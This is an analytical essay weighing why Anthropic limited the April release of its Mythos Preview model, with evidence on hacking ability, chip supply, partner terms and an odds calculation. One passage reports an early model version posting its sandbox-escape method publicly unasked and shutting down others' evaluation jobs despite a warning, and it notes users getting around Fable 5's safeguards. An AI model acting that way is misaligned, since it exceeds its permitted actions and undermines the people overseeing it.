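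The footnote is good evidence that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, because companies like to show their safety policies working and Anthropic chose not to do so here. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic would have written such a footnote 1% of the time if the policy had required the restriction and 30% of the time if it had not. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the policy required it should lower that to about 3%, and one who started at 80% should lower it to about 12%. Even if the policy did require the restriction, Anthropic had one reason to call it voluntary, which was to avoid a precedent that might bind it next time.

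Some commentators have linked the restriction to the policy regardless, including WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog. Understanding AI pointed to an appendix in which Anthropic promises to delay a model with significant capabilities if no rival has released one. In the July version of the policy, that promise covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview could not do either, so the promise would not have applied.

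The policy did affect how the partners could use the model. Anthropic put its weapons classifiers on Mythos Preview, with exemptions for approved users, and listed them as safeguards applied under the policy. For hacking, it monitored suspicious requests but did not block them, because blocking would have stopped the defenders it had invited. The monitoring sorted requests into three groups: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent, such as writing an exploit; and those that usually are, such as looking for flaws. A bank's security team could therefore ask for a working exploit without being blocked by a classifier, but a question about a dangerous pathogen could trigger a block. By Anthropic's account, the policy had no part in the decision to limit who got the model.

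The policy also required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the new model's risks. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company was late, because its partners had the model before 7 April. Anthropic said in its announcement that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, which supports the post's claim about the dates.

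Anthropic did not say in the footnote whether its legally binding Frontier Compliance Framework required the restriction. That framework does cover cyberattacks, because it defines catastrophic risk to include harm costing $1 billion, and a bad enough cyberattack could cost that much. The voluntary policy's influence on the decision was close to zero, but the legal framework's influence remains unknown.

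Had the voluntary policy been missing and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic would almost certainly still have limited the model, because the people who ran the tests would still have seen the results. Worried staff would choose a limited release if their written rules had left out a danger, but the same restriction would also suit a company with commercial reasons.

### How dangerous the model was

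The danger explanation depends on the model being unusually good at hacking, and the evidence for that is strong. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 1%, as Understanding AI noted. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that ask a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 0.67. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several others cost about $20,000 in computing.

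These results are limited because the Firefox test left out the browser's other defences and almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the model usually made only partial progress.

Outside testers' findings matter more for judging motive, because the testers had no chips to ration and no product to sell. Testers Anthropic did not name found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The simulated networks had no active defenders. According to WaveSpeed, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its full simulation of a network takeover.

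Opinion later moved in both directions. In May Lee wrote that the capacity accusation had grown louder, partly because outside analysis suggested that the advance might be less fearsome than Anthropic had claimed. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written after use of Fable 5 in June, accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified. The concession is notable because OpenAI had cited the newsletter, but it concerns whether the restriction was justified, not why Anthropic imposed it.

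The test results moderately favour the explanation that Anthropic limited the release because the model was dangerous. If the model had been ordinary, almost nobody would believe Anthropic's account. But a company that limited a release because it was short of chips could also have a dangerous model, and could then cite the danger as a respectable reason.

### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic chose organisations by the software they maintain and limited their use of the model to cybersecurity. These conditions fit the explanation that Anthropic limited the release because of the model's dangers better than the explanation that it was rationing access, since rationing would have required neither.

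The partner list is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than it seems. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all supply or invest in Anthropic, so a company trying to please its largest business partners would have invited them. A company worried about attacks would have invited them too, because they run much of the world's computing. The inclusion of open-source groups is better evidence of a safety motive, because they are unlikely to become large customers. But the $4 million that Anthropic gave them was small compared with the $100 million in credits.

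Giving away $100 million in computing credits is only weak evidence against a chip shortage. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year that week, so the credits were worth a little more than one day of sales.

The list counts more clearly against the copying explanation. Google and Microsoft both got the model, though they compete with Anthropic. They agreed to use it only for security, and Anthropic could watch for breaches, but if its main fear had been rivals learning from the model, it would not have started with two of them. Anthropic does care about copying. It had already cut off OpenAI and xAI from Claude Code for breaking its terms, and it told Fortune in June that it downgraded some requests to Fable 5 partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI. Concern about copying may explain some of Fable's limits without explaining much about Glasswing.

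### Whether Anthropic had enough chips

The best evidence for a shortage comes from Anthropic. In the leaked March draft quoted by Understanding AI, the company described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and expensive for customers too. The newsletter could not verify its copy, though Fortune had described the draft in similar terms. Anthropic had also lowered usage limits at busy hours, and customers were complaining about failures.

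A rough calculation suggests how hard a general release would have been. Suppose the model's price reflected its computing cost, so that each answer took five times as much as one from Opus 4.6, and that customers moved a tenth of their requests to it. The company would need

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

times as much computing as before. A company already cutting limits could not have found 40% more in a few weeks. Prices include profit and some customers would have balked at paying, so the real figure could have been much lower, but the shortage was probably real.

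Dario Amodei partly conceded the point. In June he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that the company had planned for computing to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in one quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year. He denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing by any reasonable standard. The plan could have been reasonable even if demand exceeded the supply of chips.

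A shortage doesn't explain very well why Anthropic restricted the model this way, though. Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale at $125 per million tokens with tight caps, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 when it ran out of chips in 2025. That would have earned more from the same hardware than giving it to 50 organisations on credit. Amodei said in the interview that withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially. He has an interest in saying so, but a company does lose sales when it keeps its best model off the market.

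The most awkward fact for Anthropic is that it withheld the whole model, including for uses nobody thought dangerous, such as summarising contracts. Anthropic could in principle have sold Mythos Preview with the hacking blocked, as it did with Fable 5 two months later. It said in April that the necessary safeguards were not ready and that it would try them first on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. A chip shortage would also lead a company to withhold the harmless uses, since they take up capacity too.

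Later events somewhat support Anthropic's answer. Stratechery reported that users apparently found ways around Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release, and the US government cited such a weakness when it cut off the model. If the June safeguards were imperfect, safeguards rushed out in April would probably have been worse.

### What changed in June

The June release is the most useful evidence because Anthropic sold one model in two forms at the same time. Mythos 5 should take about as much computing per answer as Fable 5, so saving chips alone would not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted while selling Fable 5 to everyone. The two forms differ in what they will help with, and Anthropic restricted the one that would help with hacking.

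Anthropic had also described this arrangement in its April system card, where it wrote that it planned to block the worst hacking requests on general-release models and, in many or most cases, the riskier dual-use ones. Following through on that plan doesn't prove that safety was the motive, but it makes it harder to argue that the company invented the safety explanation in June. The blocks also made Fable 5 less useful. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the model would turn away some legitimate work.

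This evidence mostly concerns June, but the disputed decision was in April. Anthropic may have gained both computing capacity and better safeguards in between. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relayed the theory that new computing deals had made the June release possible, while Penn told Fortune that Anthropic released Fable 5 then because it was more confident in its safeguards. If Anthropic had gained only one of these and still released the model, outsiders could better judge which one had been behind the April decision.

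Anthropic's planned share sale could explain why it ended the wait in June, but it cannot explain why the wait began in April. Fable 5 appeared just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing, and a company about to sell shares gains from having its best model on the market.

Marketing is the hardest explanation to test, because a company has to publicise a danger to warn people about it. A company would have announced Project Glasswing prominently whether it was sincere or boasting. The public first heard of Mythos through a leak, which was not part of any campaign. Anthropic also published some embarrassing stories about early versions of the model. In one test, a researcher asked the model to break out of its secure environment and contact him. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another case, it shut down other people's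 evaluation jobs after a warning to be careful. These stories are alarming, but they also advertise how capable the model is, so they barely help to distinguish marketing from sincere concern.

### Putting odds on the reasons

The odds form of Bayes' rule is one way to weigh the evidence. The claim is that Anthropic would have limited Mythos Preview in April even if it had plenty of chips and nothing to gain in contracts, secrecy or publicity. The alternative is that, under those conditions, it would have released the model generally. The percentages are invented to show the method, and each ratio is the first percentage divided by the second.

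| Observation | Chance if it would have limited the model anyway | Chance if it would not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large jump in hacking ability, which outside testers also found | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Access for maintainers of important software, for security work only | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Signs of a chip shortage | 50% | 75% | 2/3 |
| Hacking blocked in the June public release, with the unblocked form still limited | 75% | 25% | 3 |
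| Anthropic's denials | 95% | 95% | 1 |

Multiplying the ratios gives the combined strength of the evidence:

2 × 2 × 2/3 × 3 × 1 = 8

An observer who started at even odds would end at 8 to 1, or about 89%. A sceptic who thinks companies usually present commercial decisions as safety decisions might start at odds of 1 to 4 and end at 8 to 4, or 67%. Someone who started at 1 to 9 would end at 8 to 9, or 47%, and could still think that commercial reasons decided the matter without misreading the evidence.

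The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent, and two of them probably are not. A company that wanted a convincing safety story in April would choose security partners then and keep its story consistent in June. If those two rows count as one, with a ratio of 3, the combined strength falls from 8 to 4. The neutral observer then ends at 80% and the sceptic at 50%.

Anthropic's denials add nothing in the table, but an admission would have moved the odds a long way.

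A chip shortage may also have mattered. Anthropic may have been both unable and unwilling to serve the model widely, in which case either reason would have been enough to limit the release. Even then, the shortage would have reduced the revenue it lost by being cautious. A company with idle chips gives up a lot of revenue by withholding its best model, but one that is already turning away requests gives up less. The lost sales are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than they would be if Anthropic had chips to spare.

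### OpenAI's restricted access for security work

OpenAI also ran a restricted programme that spring, Trusted Access for Cyber, which opens its most advanced cybersecurity models to approved users. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for hacking and Anthropic's voluntary policy does not, yet both companies reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for people they had vetted. A written threshold was therefore not necessary for this kind of safeguard, though it may still have affected OpenAI's version, as with the limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in September.

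OpenAI had just told its investors that it had more computing power than Anthropic, so a shortage is a poor explanation for its decision to restrict hacking abilities. But OpenAI kept the rest of its model on sale, and the capacity argument is about why Anthropic held back its entire model.

In June OpenAI went further and limited the whole of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. From outside, the release looked much like Anthropic's in April, but the reason was different. Reece presumed that the government was using the same list of companies for GPT-5.6 and Mythos, and said that its handling of the two models had, intentionally or not, shortened Anthropic's perceived lead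 by a couple of weeks.

The government's objection at the end of April cannot have caused the restriction that Anthropic announced on April 7, but it can explain why the list of partners did not grow faster afterwards. The government may also have influenced the release earlier. Anthropic wrote in its April announcement that it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, but it did not disclose whether any of them had asked it to hold the model back.

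### What would decide the case

Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require the restriction. The most likely main reason for it was concern about hacking. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have sold Mythos Preview in April with hacking blocked if it had owned enough chips, or whether a legal duty or an official request contributed to the decision.

The most useful single document for explaining the limited release would be Anthropic's launch plan from mid-February, before staff had used the model widely and seen what it could do. If the plan reserved chips for a general release in the spring and Anthropic cancelled that reservation after the hacking results, the danger changed the decision. If the plan already limited the model to a few customers because Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more, the danger later gave the company a better reason for something it was going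 to do anyway.

Successive versions of the leaked announcement would be a partial substitute, because they would show when the limited release first appeared in the text and whether the text discussed chips or attackers at that point. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview under its compliance framework would help answer the legal question, as would any notes of what officials requested before 7 April.
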